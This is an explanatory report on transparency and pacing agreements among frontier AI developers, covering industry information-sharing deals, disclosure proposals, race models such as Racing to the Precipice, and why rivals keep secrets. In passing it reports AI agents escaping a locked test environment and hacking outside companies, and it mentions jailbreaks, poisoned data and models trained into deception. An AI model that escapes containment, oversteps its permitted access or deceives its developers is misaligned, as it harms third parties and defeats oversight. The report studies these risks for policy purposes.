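# Can AI companies agree to be open with one another about AI development, given competition and international rivalry?

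## What would AI companies tell each other, and what have they agreed so far?

A frontier developer is a company or state project that trains AI models at or near the highest current capability. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI are the best-known American ones, and China has several more. They compete for customers, staff and computing power. Each also learns things about its own models that would make its rivals safer if they knew them, such as a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safeguards, or a test result suggesting that the next model could help someone make a pathogen.

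In a transparency agreement, several AI developers promise to disclose specified facts about their models, safety practices or incidents to each other, to a third party or to the public. These agreements can differ widely in what the companies disclose, to whom, and when. For example, companies might promise to tell a government within days if a model breaks out of its test environment, or to tell competitors how large next year's training run will be.

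### What, to whom and when

A deliberately narrow bargain has been running since March 2025 among the members of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry-funded non-profit through which several large US developers exchange safety information. The members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), they share three kinds of information:

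- vulnerabilities, meaning flaws in a model or its safeguards, such as jailbreaks (inputs that get past the safeguards) and poisoned training data;
- threats, meaning particular attackers and their methods of getting at a model or manipulating it;
- capabilities of concern, meaning abilities of a model that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks.

Recipients may use this information only for a fixed list of safety and security purposes. A company that learns of a jailbreak from a rival can train its own model to resist it or add it to its tests, but has no licence to use the information commercially. The three categories of information do not include training plans or computing power.

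Those are the subject of a short paper by a Cambridge researcher. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, lists eight things a company could disclose before a large training run begins:

- the expected start and end dates;
- the expected compute, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), the single arithmetic steps of the run;
- a description of the training data, including any biological sequence data and any steps against poisoning;
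- the expected capability of the model, and whether it will come near a risk threshold;
- how the company will monitor capabilities and risks during the run;
- the location, owner, energy source and size of the computing clusters;
- physical, personnel and cybersecurity measures;
- which internal teams and outside bodies will test the model, with what support and for how many weeks.

Several of these facts can be checked against one another. Compute, data and capability tend to rise together in fairly regular patterns, which researchers call scaling laws, so a company that announced an enormous run but a modest model would raise doubts about its disclosures. Belfield also argues that disclosure would take little effort, since a company planning such a run already has all eight facts.

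Deciding who should see them is harder. Belfield proposes that companies tell the public whether they consider their security sufficient, and give the details to their home government. The identity of the outside testers is hardly sensitive, because companies publish it after training in their system cards, the technical documents that accompany a release. But the dates, the compute, the data, the expected capability and the clusters could all help a competitor work out when a model will arrive, how good it will be or what it cost. Belfield writes that the benefits and drawbacks must be weighed for each of these five, but leaves that to others. This is a gap in the proposal, because these are the items rivals would most like to see.

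Belfield writes about disclosure to governments and the public, and mentions competitors mostly as people who might exploit what they read. There is also a legal reason for this focus. According to Belfield, sharing facts privately among a few competitors might raise problems under competition law, but publishing the same facts or giving them to a government should not. Companies could address this by using a trusted intermediary, which receives confidential information from rivals and passes on only what they have agreed to share. The Forum currently comes closest to that role.

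The Forum distinguishes three activities that people often confuse. Information sharing goes on all the time, in several directions, before anything in particular has gone wrong. Incident reporting is formal, one-way notice that something has gone wrong, usually given to an authority within a deadline and required by a law or an order. Incident response is containing and repairing the damage while it is happening, which the company concerned mostly does itself.

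The Forum wants to keep them apart because a company will mention fewer near misses to its peers if mentioning one triggers a legal duty to report it. That seems right, but the argument is also convenient for the Forum, whose members would have to do the reporting. In the same paper, the Forum asks for reporting duties to be narrowly defined.

### Disclosing is one promise, slowing down is another

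In a pacing agreement, developers accept limits on how fast they develop or release more capable models. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing slightly more narrowly, as moderating when AIs above a specified capability level come into being within a jurisdiction. Under either definition, a pacing agreement requires more than exchanging information.

The Forum's agreement is an example of transparency without pacing. As the Forum describes it, a member could warn the other five about a dangerous capability and release the model the next day. The obvious example of a pacing agreement is a coordinated, verified pause in development, which nobody has signed. Anthropic raised the possibility in a June 2026 essay on recursive self-improvement, the prospect of an AI system that can design and build its own successor. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully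 Agree to Pause?*, warned that antitrust law might prevent such a pause. Every participant would have to stop doing something it would otherwise do, and would want proof that the others had stopped too.

AI companies considering a slowdown face a prisoner's dilemma, as the headline of Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) puts it. Each company may prefer that everyone slow down, but each loses by slowing down alone. Disclosure has a milder version of the same problem, called free riding, in which a company benefits from others' disclosures or restraint without contributing itself.

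An agreement to limit the pace of AI development depends on transparency, because nobody can enforce a limit without facts. In November 2026, according to thezvi's newsletter *AI #196*, OpenAI published figures on how its models' perplexity in pretraining had improved over time. (Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.) OpenAI called on other companies to publish theirs and proposed the figure as a pacing measure. A company could publish its perplexity for years without agreeing to pacing, which would mean promising not to let the figure fall faster than an agreed rate. In a blueprint for federal legislation, OpenAI says that democratic processes should decide the pace of AI, rather than any single company.

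### The promises on record

Seven arrangements make up most of the record between 2023 and 2026. The evidence for two of them, the testing talks between OpenAI and Anthropic and the AI standards body, is largely press reporting. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* covers the talks. They lapsed after reaching the contracts stage, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026), an article on an investors' site. OpenAI has confirmed work on the standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026), but the hoped-for launch date comes from unnamed sources in The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. The National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* gives the terms of the White House accord.

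| Date | Arrangement | In one line |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | White House voluntary commitments | Seven US companies promise, among other things, to share information on managing AI risks with each other, governments and researchers |
| May 2024 | Frontier AI Safety Commitments, Seoul | Sixteen companies promise to publish safety frameworks and to be transparent about following them, with exceptions |
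| March 2025 | Frontier Model Forum agreement | Member firms agree to share vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern |
| July 2026 | "Pacing the Frontier" letter | More than 1,100 employees ask the US government to support work on tools for pacing AI development |
| Reported September 2026 | OpenAI–Anthropic testing talks | The two companies come close to a deal to stress-test each other's models, and the deal lapses |
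| September 2026 | Planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic prepare a standards body, hoping for a launch by early 2027 |
| 29 September 2026 | White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Six companies promise internal controls, outside auditors and regular meetings on standards, without legal force |

Much of the later argument depends on the wording of the Seoul commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced on 21 May 2024. AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, has the full text under the title *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The sixteen original signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI, Mistral AI from France, Samsung and Naver from South Korea, and Zhipu.ai from China. More organisations had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's page of the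 same title (2024).

Each signatory promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France. In it, the company would set thresholds for intolerable risk, explain how it would keep its models below them, and say what it would do if a model came too close. In Paragraph VII, the transparency clause, companies promise to be open with the public about how they carry out the other commitments, except where openness would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". They should still give "trusted actors", including their home governments, the information they withhold from the public.

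So each company decides for itself what is disproportionate, and nobody is assigned to overrule it. Paragraph VII does not mention competitors. The closest thing to a promise about them is an undertaking, in a list of good practices, "to work toward information sharing", with no recipient, subject or date specified.

Paragraph IV goes further than disclosure. The signatories commit, "in the extreme", not to develop or deploy a model at all if they cannot keep its risks below the thresholds. I would not count this as a pacing agreement in the sense used here, because each company sets its own thresholds, assesses its own safeguards and stops only itself. A rival with laxer thresholds could carry on without breaking any promise.

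By the summer of 2026, the discussion had shifted from what AI companies disclose to how fast they develop AI. On 21 July, according to Axios, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two outside companies. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a letter with 1,171 signatories by one count, followed a week later. The signatories argue that the leading companies may be close to automating AI research, that capabilities could then advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems, and that no company or country wants to slow down alone. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed to pace AI development deliberately.

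The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that the signatories want a working way to slow the research if needed, but are not asking for a pause. They disagree about much else. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he signed because he would rather have a plan than react in a panic. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, would like the companies to start designing the mechanisms themselves before the government gets involved.

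The senior signatories include the chief executive of Anthropic and the chief scientist of OpenAI, but they signed as individuals. In replies reported in The Business Times' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks*, the companies were sympathetic but made no commitments. OpenAI said the world might need to pace AI "at some point in the future".

The most definite plan came in September from Anthropic's chief executive. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed three steps:

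1. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company gives a team of outside assessors ongoing access similar to an employee's. They check that the company follows its safety practices, report incidents, and help assess the alignment (roughly, whether a model's behaviour matches what its makers intend) of training processes as well as finished models.
2. **Democratic coordination.** Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei concedes that some of this is "legally challenging" and will need government support.
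3. **Global coordination.** The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as that is possible, and take seriously the difficulty of verifying compliance.

Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators immediately and unilaterally, but the other two steps depend on other people. Amodei does not insist on the order of the steps. He explicitly defines pacing as taking enough time to align and safeguard a model, with outsiders confirming that the company has done so, rather than halting training. Embedded evaluation is a transparency measure, but Amodei wants it largely because it would let others verify a promise to slow down. Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) reported that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators and outlined legislation that would include limits on how fast AI can improve itself.

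### What stands in the way

In October 2026, Reuters reported in *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (The Indian Express) that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish, because they feared that trade secrets would reach rivals. Anthropic replied that this did not describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval rights over the full text of reports. Even with goodwill, openness is difficult because what a company regards as intellectual property can be what an outsider needs to judge a model's risk.

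The companies also worry about competition law. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) describes a fear inside the labs that working with competitors on safety will attract antitrust scrutiny, and quotes Anthropic asking regulators for guidance on what they permit. In the United States, companies can ask the authorities for an opinion beforehand, but Just Security notes that the answer often takes months. It also says antitrust fears have kept US companies from coordinating a response to hostile distillation campaigns, which train one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model.

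Smaller developers have a different complaint, which is that disclosure may not be cheap for them. Belfield calls it cheap relative to the price of a frontier training run, but these companies have never paid for one. They also have little say in the existing arrangements. Just Security notes that no start-ups or smaller companies belong to the Frontier Model Forum. Some of them publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, and a duty to monitor how people use a model is hard to meet when other people run their own copies.

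Some developers will not take part. Zhipu.ai was the only company from mainland China among the original sixteen at Seoul, and no mainland Chinese company belongs to the Forum or signed the White House accord. No military or intelligence programme is listed as a participant in any of the three. These absences matter more for some promises than for others. A warning about a jailbreak helps the companies that receive it even if others are missing, but a company that slows down loses ground to every rival that does not.

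## When does shared information make an AI race safer, and when more dangerous?

Sharing information could make AI development safer in at least four ways. Some work between just two companies, but others need nearly all developers to take part, and no existing arrangement includes every frontier developer.

### How sharing could lower risk

The simplest benefit of sharing information is that companies can warn each other of dangers. Suppose a company discovers that its model can get out of a test environment by exploiting a flaw in a common piece of software. If it tells a rival, the rival can look for the same flaw in its own environment and fix it before anything escapes. Two companies can benefit from this even if others stay out, though they miss the others' warnings. They gain more when their systems are similar, since a fault that comes from one company's unusual training data may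 not exist anywhere else.

Companies can also pool evidence of a danger that is too rare for any of them to establish alone. Imagine a failure that happens once in every 1,000 tests. A company that runs 500 tests has a 61% chance of never seeing it. If six companies run 500 tests each and combine the results, they have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, and on average they will see it three times. (This assumes that their tests are comparable and their models fail equally often, which is generous.)

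A company working alone may collect too little evidence about dangerous capabilities. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024) presents a theoretical model of how developers test for these capabilities, in which competition encourages them to keep evaluations short. If they also observe only a few jumps in capability, they learn little about how capability relates to danger, and they can keep underestimating the danger until it suddenly surprises them. Pooling evidence would give each company more jumps to learn from. A handful of companies can do this, but if only the most careful ones contribute, the pooled evidence might understate the danger at other companies.

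Shared information can reassure companies that their rivals are being careful, but only if every developer with a realistic chance of getting ahead provides proof. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) explains that a company that spends less on safety and testing can move faster, which improves its expected place in the race and worsens everyone else's, so the others have a reason to cut back too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of a company that delays a release for more testing and risks losing market share to a less cautious competitor. If every serious competitor could prove that it had done the testing, none would have to skimp for fear of being the only careful one. If only five out of six did so, uncertainty about the sixth may be enough to keep the other five hurrying. A developer that is far behind could withhold this proof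 without doing much damage.

Lastly, shared facts give governments evidence to act on. If only one company reports a dangerous capability, officials may suspect it of advertising, or of wanting rules that would burden its rivals. The same finding is harder to dismiss when several companies report it and have measured it in the same way. A few companies can start sharing without the rest, because a law based on their evidence would also bind domestic companies that had disclosed nothing. The law would not bind foreign companies, however, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that governments face much the same trade-off as companies if they think other countries are not taking comparable measures.

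In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, one anonymous participant suggested that government could make the AI race less intense by helping competing developers report incidents and share information. This was not a finding of the survey, but it reflects a common hope.

### The case against: *Racing to the Precipice*

The hope depends on companies becoming more careful when they learn more. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a simple mathematical model in which learning about rivals can make them less careful. Several teams are racing to build the first powerful AI, and the model has five ingredients:

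- Capability is how good a team is at building AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely. A large µ means that skill mostly decides the race, and a small µ means that a team can gain a lot by cutting corners.
- The safety level, s, is how many precautions a team takes, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete).
- The winner is the team with the highest score, which is its capability minus its safety level. Precautions therefore slow a team down.
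- The outcome depends only on the winner's safety level. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.
- Enmity, e, is how much a team minds a rival's success. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e. At e = 0, it does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Each team picks the safety level that is best for it given what the others choose (a Nash equilibrium).

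Armstrong and colleagues then compare three conditions. With no information, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. They thought this was close to the situation of AI researchers in 2013, who knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. With private information, each team knows only its own capability. With public information, every team knows every team's capability.

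### A worked example

Suppose two teams have public information, a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, and the leader wants a safety level of 0.5. If the laggard lets the leader win, the laggard's expected payoff is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If it instead cuts its own safety level to just under 0.3, it overtakes the leader and its expected payoff is just under 0.3. Overtaking is better for the laggard, so the leader has to choose a safety level below 0.5 to stay ahead.

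Now suppose the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4. Letting the leader win is worth 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 to the laggard. To overtake, the laggard would have to cut its own safety level to just under 0.2, and winning would then be worth just under 0.2 to it, so it no longer gains by overtaking. The leader wins, and the probability of disaster is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6.

In general, the laggard overtakes if s − lead is greater than s × (1 − e). The highest safety level the leader can choose without being overtaken is therefore the lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula, which here yields 0.2/0.5 = 0.4.

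A larger lead makes the race safer. If the lead is 0.4 instead of 0.2, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.8 and the probability of disaster falls to 0.2. With a lead of 0.5 or more, the leader takes every precaution. If the lead shrinks to 0.05, the probability of disaster is 0.9. Lower enmity also makes the race safer. With a lead of 0.2, the probability of disaster is 0.8 at maximum enmity, 0.2 at enmity of 0.25, and zero at enmity of 0.2 or less.

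Proof that a rival is careful helps if a company is cutting corners out of fear, but it can backfire if the company simply wants to win. In the same example, if the leader proves to the laggard that it will take complete precautions, the laggard could win with a safety level just under 0.8. That is worth almost 0.8 to the laggard, compared with 0.5 for standing aside, so it overtakes.

### Why knowing more can be worse

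In the worked example, both teams know exactly how close they are. To see whether that knowledge is dangerous overall, one has to average over all the leads that could have come up. The formulas in *Racing to the Precipice* give these probabilities of disaster for two teams:

| Importance of skill (µ) | Enmity (e) | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
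| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 4 | 1 | 0% | 8% | 23% |

In the last row, public information is almost three times as dangerous as private information, the result that made the model well known. When teams know only their own capability, the weak ones take the big risks. A weak team wins only if its rivals are weak too, which becomes unlikely when skill matters a lot. When teams know each other's capability, even a very strong team takes big risks if a rival is close behind, and strong teams are in close races fairly often. For two teams, the danger under private information shrinks with the square of µ, while the danger under public information shrinks only in proportion to µ.

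In the first row, however, public information cuts the probability of disaster from 56% to 42%, because a team that turns out to have a comfortable lead can take precautions without falling behind. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge in the body of their paper that public information can be safer when µ and enmity are low. They write in the abstract that danger increases the more teams know about each other's capabilities, but their formulas don't support that as a general rule.

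The column for no information is always the safest, but it isn't much use as advice, because companies that train and test models know a good deal about their own capability and cannot forget it. The realistic choice is between keeping that information private and making it public, and which is safer depends on the race.

More competitors can also make a race more dangerous. With µ = 1, enmity of 0.5 and public information, going from two teams to five raises the probability of disaster from 42% to 67%. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a similar result from a 2026 model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, in which splitting an industry among more firms shifts a fixed pool of resources towards speed.

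### How much luck is in the race?

In *Racing to the Precipice*, the team with the highest score always wins. Real research involves luck, so *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) lets the weaker side win sometimes. The paper is about two states racing for a dangerous military technology, but it otherwise keeps most of the earlier model.

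Their important addition is decisiveness, m, which measures how reliably a small advantage wins the race. Consider a side whose capability minus safety level is 0.2 higher than its rival's. It wins half the time at m = 0, 73% of the time at m = 5, and 88% at m = 10. In the limit of infinite m, it always wins, as in the original model.

Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public information is safer than private information unless decisiveness is high. In their main numerical example, where enmity is 0.9 and µ is 1.44, the ranking switches when decisiveness (m) reaches 6. At that point, the side with a 0.2 advantage wins about 77% of the time. When decisiveness is lower, luck matters more, so cutting corners adds less to a side's chance of winning. Two sides that know they are evenly matched respond by raising their safety levels quickly, while sides that know only their own capability respond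 slowly.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with historical races. In the late 1950s, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted about Soviet missile production, and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States rushed to catch up. By the time it learned in 1961 that the Soviet Union had only 4 intercontinental missiles, it had 40 of its own. Emery-Xu and colleagues think that honest and credible disclosure might have prevented this build-up. Einstein similarly regretted his part in the atomic bomb, and later said that he would have done nothing for it if he had known that Germany would fail to build one.

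The launch of Sputnik in 1957 has been cited as an example of openness making a race more dangerous. The United States had given its own satellite programme little attention, but made it a priority after seeing how far the Soviet Union had got, and launched a satellite four months later.

Emery-Xu and colleagues chose four races to fit four categories (a large or small gap, with public or private information), so the cases illustrate their argument more than they test it. They also concede that the space race was probably less dangerous than many others. Still, Khrushchev's missile claims were a disclosure in a sense, and they show that a disclosure nobody can check may be worse than none.

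Emery-Xu and colleagues expect the AI race to be less decisive early on, when nobody knows which methods will work, and more decisive as the returns to effort become predictable. Scaling laws have made the returns to a larger training run fairly predictable, which suggests that the race is more decisive now than it was in 2013. In 2023, Emery-Xu and colleagues cited expert opinion that transformative AI was decades away, but the employees who signed the *Pacing the Frontier* letter in July 2026 thought that the leading companies might be close to automating AI research. If they are right, the race may be approaching the stage at which telling rivals about progress is most dangerous.

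### Three assumptions worth doubting

*Racing to the Precipice* assumes a single winner. In the 2026 market, AI companies sell competing products, and a company with the second-best model still has customers. Losing a round is bad for a company but survivable, so enmity is probably well below 1 in ordinary commercial competition. The single-winner assumption better fits a future that some people fear, in which the first company to automate AI research leaves the others behind for good.

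The second assumption is that only the winner can cause a disaster. This is hard to defend for AI, because a company in fourth place can also release a model that helps someone make a weapon. When Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's precautions count for up to half of overall safety, the danger goes up. Each side gets only part of the benefit of its own caution, so it takes fewer precautions, and the loser, who is more likely to be weak and reckless, has more effect on overall safety. This strengthens the case for sending warnings to companies that are behind, since their mistakes can hurt everyone.

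A large lead is probably not always safe, either. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, models international races in which competitors decide when to deploy a technology they have not yet made safe. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard doesn't use the risky technology unless it catches up. But when the rivals are very hostile, a larger gap makes the race more dangerous, according to Emery-Xu and colleagues' summary of this work. Showing a very hostile rival that it is far behind might therefore not make it more cautious.

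The third assumption matters most for transparency agreements. *Racing to the Precipice* assumes that teams learn nothing from each other's safety work, so each unit of precaution always lowers a team's score by one unit. But exchanging safety information could let teams take the same precautions with a smaller loss of score. Suppose two companies share a technique that halves this loss for both. In the worked example, this has the same effect as doubling the lead, even if the companies remain just as hostile to each other. The leader can raise its safety level from 0.4 to 0.8, and the probability of disaster falls from 0.6 to 0.2.

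Armstrong and colleagues suggest that sharing technologies or discoveries could also build trust and reduce enmity. *The IAEA Solution* describes a bargain in which the leader shares some technical discoveries and the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology. In that model, the bargain sometimes holds without an outside enforcer because both sides prefer it to racing.

### Telling rivals about hazards, and telling them about progress

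The warning in *Racing to the Precipice* is only about sharing how capable each rival is. Everyone in the model already knows how likely a given level of precautions is to end in disaster, so they have no information about hazards left to share. The paper is therefore a poor argument against sharing jailbreaks.

Hazard information is about how AI systems fail or cause harm and how to prevent it, such as a jailbreak, a way a model escaped its test environment, or a training method that made a model deceptive. A company that receives it learns what to be careful about. Progress information is about how far a developer has got and how fast it is moving. Most of the items in Belfield's list that would interest competitors are of this kind. They can help a company judge how close the race is, which may make it more careful or less.

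*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues that information about progress can do damage. When a company announces a breakthrough, its competitors are under pressure to respond with releases of their own, and they often cut planned safety evaluations short. The paper doesn't measure this effect, but there is a little experimental support for it. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of people chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development, where the unsafe option was faster. Falling behind drove players to make unsafe choices. The players were not companies, and the risk of an unsafe choice fell on the player who made it, while an AI disaster could hurt everyone. Still, the players were reacting to their position in the race, which is what progress information reveals.

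Sharing information about hazards has its own dangers. If a working jailbreak leaks, attackers can use it. Evidence that a feared problem is rare also gives a company less reason to hold back, which could be good if the evidence is sound but bad if it comes from a few weak tests.

Some facts belong to both kinds. If a company warns that its new model can help someone design a pathogen, it also tells competitors how good the model is at biology. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that even a proof-of-concept demonstration can increase competition. Frontier Model Forum members share information about vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern. Capabilities of concern are the most likely to have this problem. Vulnerabilities and threats mostly reveal weaknesses, so they are safer to exchange among whichever companies are willing.

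### When rivals can respond

This doesn't mean that companies should always keep their progress secret. In *Racing to the Precipice*, each team chooses its safety level once and then the race ends. Teams can't slow down, check whether the others have done the same, and speed up again if they haven't. Two economic models from 2026 allow this, and sharing progress information looks considerably better in them.

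*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that constantly choose how fast to develop AI. Safety research advances at a steady speed. If the more capable firm gets ahead of that research, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits forever. They can race at full speed or pace themselves by staying level with safety research.

The result depends on the size of the risk. Racing makes both firms' profits grow faster. If the disaster rate is lower than this extra growth, they race, and no promise to hold back can last. At intermediate risk, either outcome is possible because each firm is willing to hold back only if the other does. At high risk, a firm would hold back for a while even against a rival that always raced, so permanent racing by both is no longer an equilibrium.

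Let g be the speed of safety research as a fraction of the firms' top speed, α the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits, and β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them. The two cutoffs for the disaster rate are (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α. The first is the extra profit growth when both firms race instead of pacing themselves, and the second is the extra profit growth one firm gets from its own racing. With g = 0.5, α = 2 and β = 1, as in one of the paper's examples, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.

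Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that firms can hide new models until they deploy them. A firm that breaks its promise can then race until its rival notices. If safety research moves at half the firms' top speed and a model stays hidden for six months, the firm gains a lead equal to three months of full-speed work. At intermediate risk, firms keep pacing only if this delay is short enough. Embedded evaluators who track a company's internal models could shorten it, which supports Amodei's reason for wanting them. But if the firms consider the risk low, transparency doesn't help, because they would rather race even when they can see everything.

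Faster news about a rival does not always make a race safer. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a race in which each firm can only develop at full speed or stop for good. If firms learn too slowly that a rival has stopped, both may race forever, since the first to stop makes no progress while the other continues. Faster news makes stopping first more attractive. But it also makes it more attractive to wait until the other firm has definitely stopped, and if both firms wait, neither stops.

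When firms are unsure whether their rival would ever stop, a modest improvement in monitoring might make things worse before a larger one makes them better. In one numerical example, each firm thinks there is only about an 8% chance that its rival is willing to stop at all. If news about the other firm takes more than about 2.3 units of time to arrive on average, the firms can still agree to stop together immediately. If it takes between roughly 0.6 and 2.3 units, that agreement breaks down because each firm prefers to wait and see. When news is faster still, stopping first becomes worthwhile. These units are abstract and can't be converted into months of AI development.

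Both models have only two firms, and neither includes an outsider that keeps racing whatever the others do. The firms in the models also know how large the danger is, but AI companies do not. Fudenberg and Koh assume that firms care about a disaster only because it ends their profits. If firms also cared about the harm to everyone else, pacing would be easier to sustain.

OpenAI's published perplexity figures could make an AI race safer or more dangerous, depending on whether companies have agreed to limit their pace. Without a limit, the figures help competitors judge how close the race is, and *Racing to the Precipice* finds the most danger in a close, decisive race. If companies had agreed on a limit, each could use the figures to check that the others were keeping to it. Publishing them before agreeing on a limit therefore carries some risk, especially if the leading companies are close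 together.

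## Why do rivals keep secrets, and can safety information be separated from them?

A warning between rivals is most useful when it is specific, and specific facts about a model are what companies most want to hide. They mainly guard six things:

- Training methods are the recipe for a model, including the experiments that failed along the way. A rival with the recipe could skip much of the trial and error.
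- Training data shows where a model's abilities come from, and sometimes whose work the company copied.
- Compute reveals roughly what a model cost and how a company divides its resources between teams.
- Release dates help rivals to time their own launches and price cuts.
- Model weights let a thief run the model without paying to train it, and strip out its safeguards.
- Unresolved safety failures are things that a company knows its model does wrong and has not fixed. Attackers could exploit them, and so could lawyers.

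Companies keep these secrets to limit their legal risk as well as to protect a commercial lead. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that companies are reluctant to describe their training data partly because of copyright suits, one of which Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion. It adds that good capability scores help sell a model, while published evidence of its risks could help an injured customer sue. xAI challenged a Californian law on disclosing training data in court, arguing that disclosure would destroy the value of its training pipeline, according to AlgeriaTech News' *The Most Capable Models Are Now the Most Opaque*.

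Companies also keep secrets to protect their reputations. The Congressional Research Service's *Legislation to Facilitate Cybersecurity Information Sharing* notes that a company may hide a cyberattack because it fears for its sales or share price. An AI company that discovers alarming behaviour in its own model has the same worry. But investors can also give companies a reason to be open. Nine of the 13 companies that Wan and colleagues studied publish some kind of roadmap for future models or products, and a promising roadmap can help raise money for the next training run.

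### How much do companies disclose?

Researchers at Stanford and other universities regularly try to measure this with the Foundation Model Transparency Index. The latest edition, from December 2025, scores 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators: 34 on the resources used to build the company's flagship model, 30 on the model itself, and 36 on its use. Seven companies wrote their own reports, and the researchers compiled the other six from public documents. Two researchers scored each indicator independently, agreeing 89.4% of the time, and the companies could then contest their scores.

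Companies scored an average of 40.69 out of 100 on the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Meta fell from 60 to 31 and Mistral from 55 to 18, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI Is on the Decline*. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

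The fall in the average score probably overstates the decline in openness. The researchers replaced 55 of the 100 indicators, kept only nine unchanged, and made several of the others stricter. They also added Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI, which all scored below average. Without those four, the average would have been about 49. But some companies did become more secretive. AI21 Labs published its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024, but not in 2025.

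Companies disclosed least about the properties of their training data, such as its size and mix of languages, scoring 15% on average. They scored 25% on how people use their models and 26% on compute. Wan and colleagues note that the developers that disclose least about compute made the models thought to have used the most.

Wan and colleagues attribute most of the variation in disclosure to companies' choices, because IBM earned every point for disclosing the resources behind its model while Midjourney and Mistral earned none. But IBM may be weak evidence for this. It put the total cost of its model at about $10 million, and Writer, the only other company to publish a cost, gave $7–8 million. Neither was trying to build the most capable model, so their disclosures revealed little of use to rivals. DeepSeek is better evidence, since it disclosed the hardware and duration of its final training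 run while competing with the leading American companies.

OpenAI and Anthropic already disclose quite a lot about hazards while revealing almost nothing about how they build their models. In the Index, each scored 60% on risks and 80% on safeguards added to the model, but 0% on both compute and data properties. xAI scored 0% on both risks and safeguards, so not every company does this. The Index only covers what companies tell the public, though, and the models it scored, such as Claude 4 and o3, have since been replaced.

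### Why firms would rather listen than talk

Even a company with nothing to hide might be tempted to free ride on its rivals' warnings. Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003), in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, modelled two firms that spend money to protect their computers and can share what they learn. They assumed unusually friendly conditions, in which sharing costs nothing and neither firm profits when the other suffers a breach.

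Suppose each firm would spend 100 on security if it worked alone. In the simplest version of the model, a dollar's worth of shared knowledge protects the recipient as much as a dollar of its own spending does. If both firms share half of what they learn, each spends about 67 and receives knowledge worth about 33 from the other. They are as safe as before, and each saves a third of its budget.

If one firm stops sharing, the other loses its help and goes back to spending 100. The first firm still receives half of that, worth 50, so it only has to spend 50 itself. It saves another 17 by making its partner spend more. The partner has the same incentive to stop sharing, and if neither shares, both spend 100 again. Gordon and colleagues conclude that when firms choose freely how much to share, the only equilibrium is no sharing.

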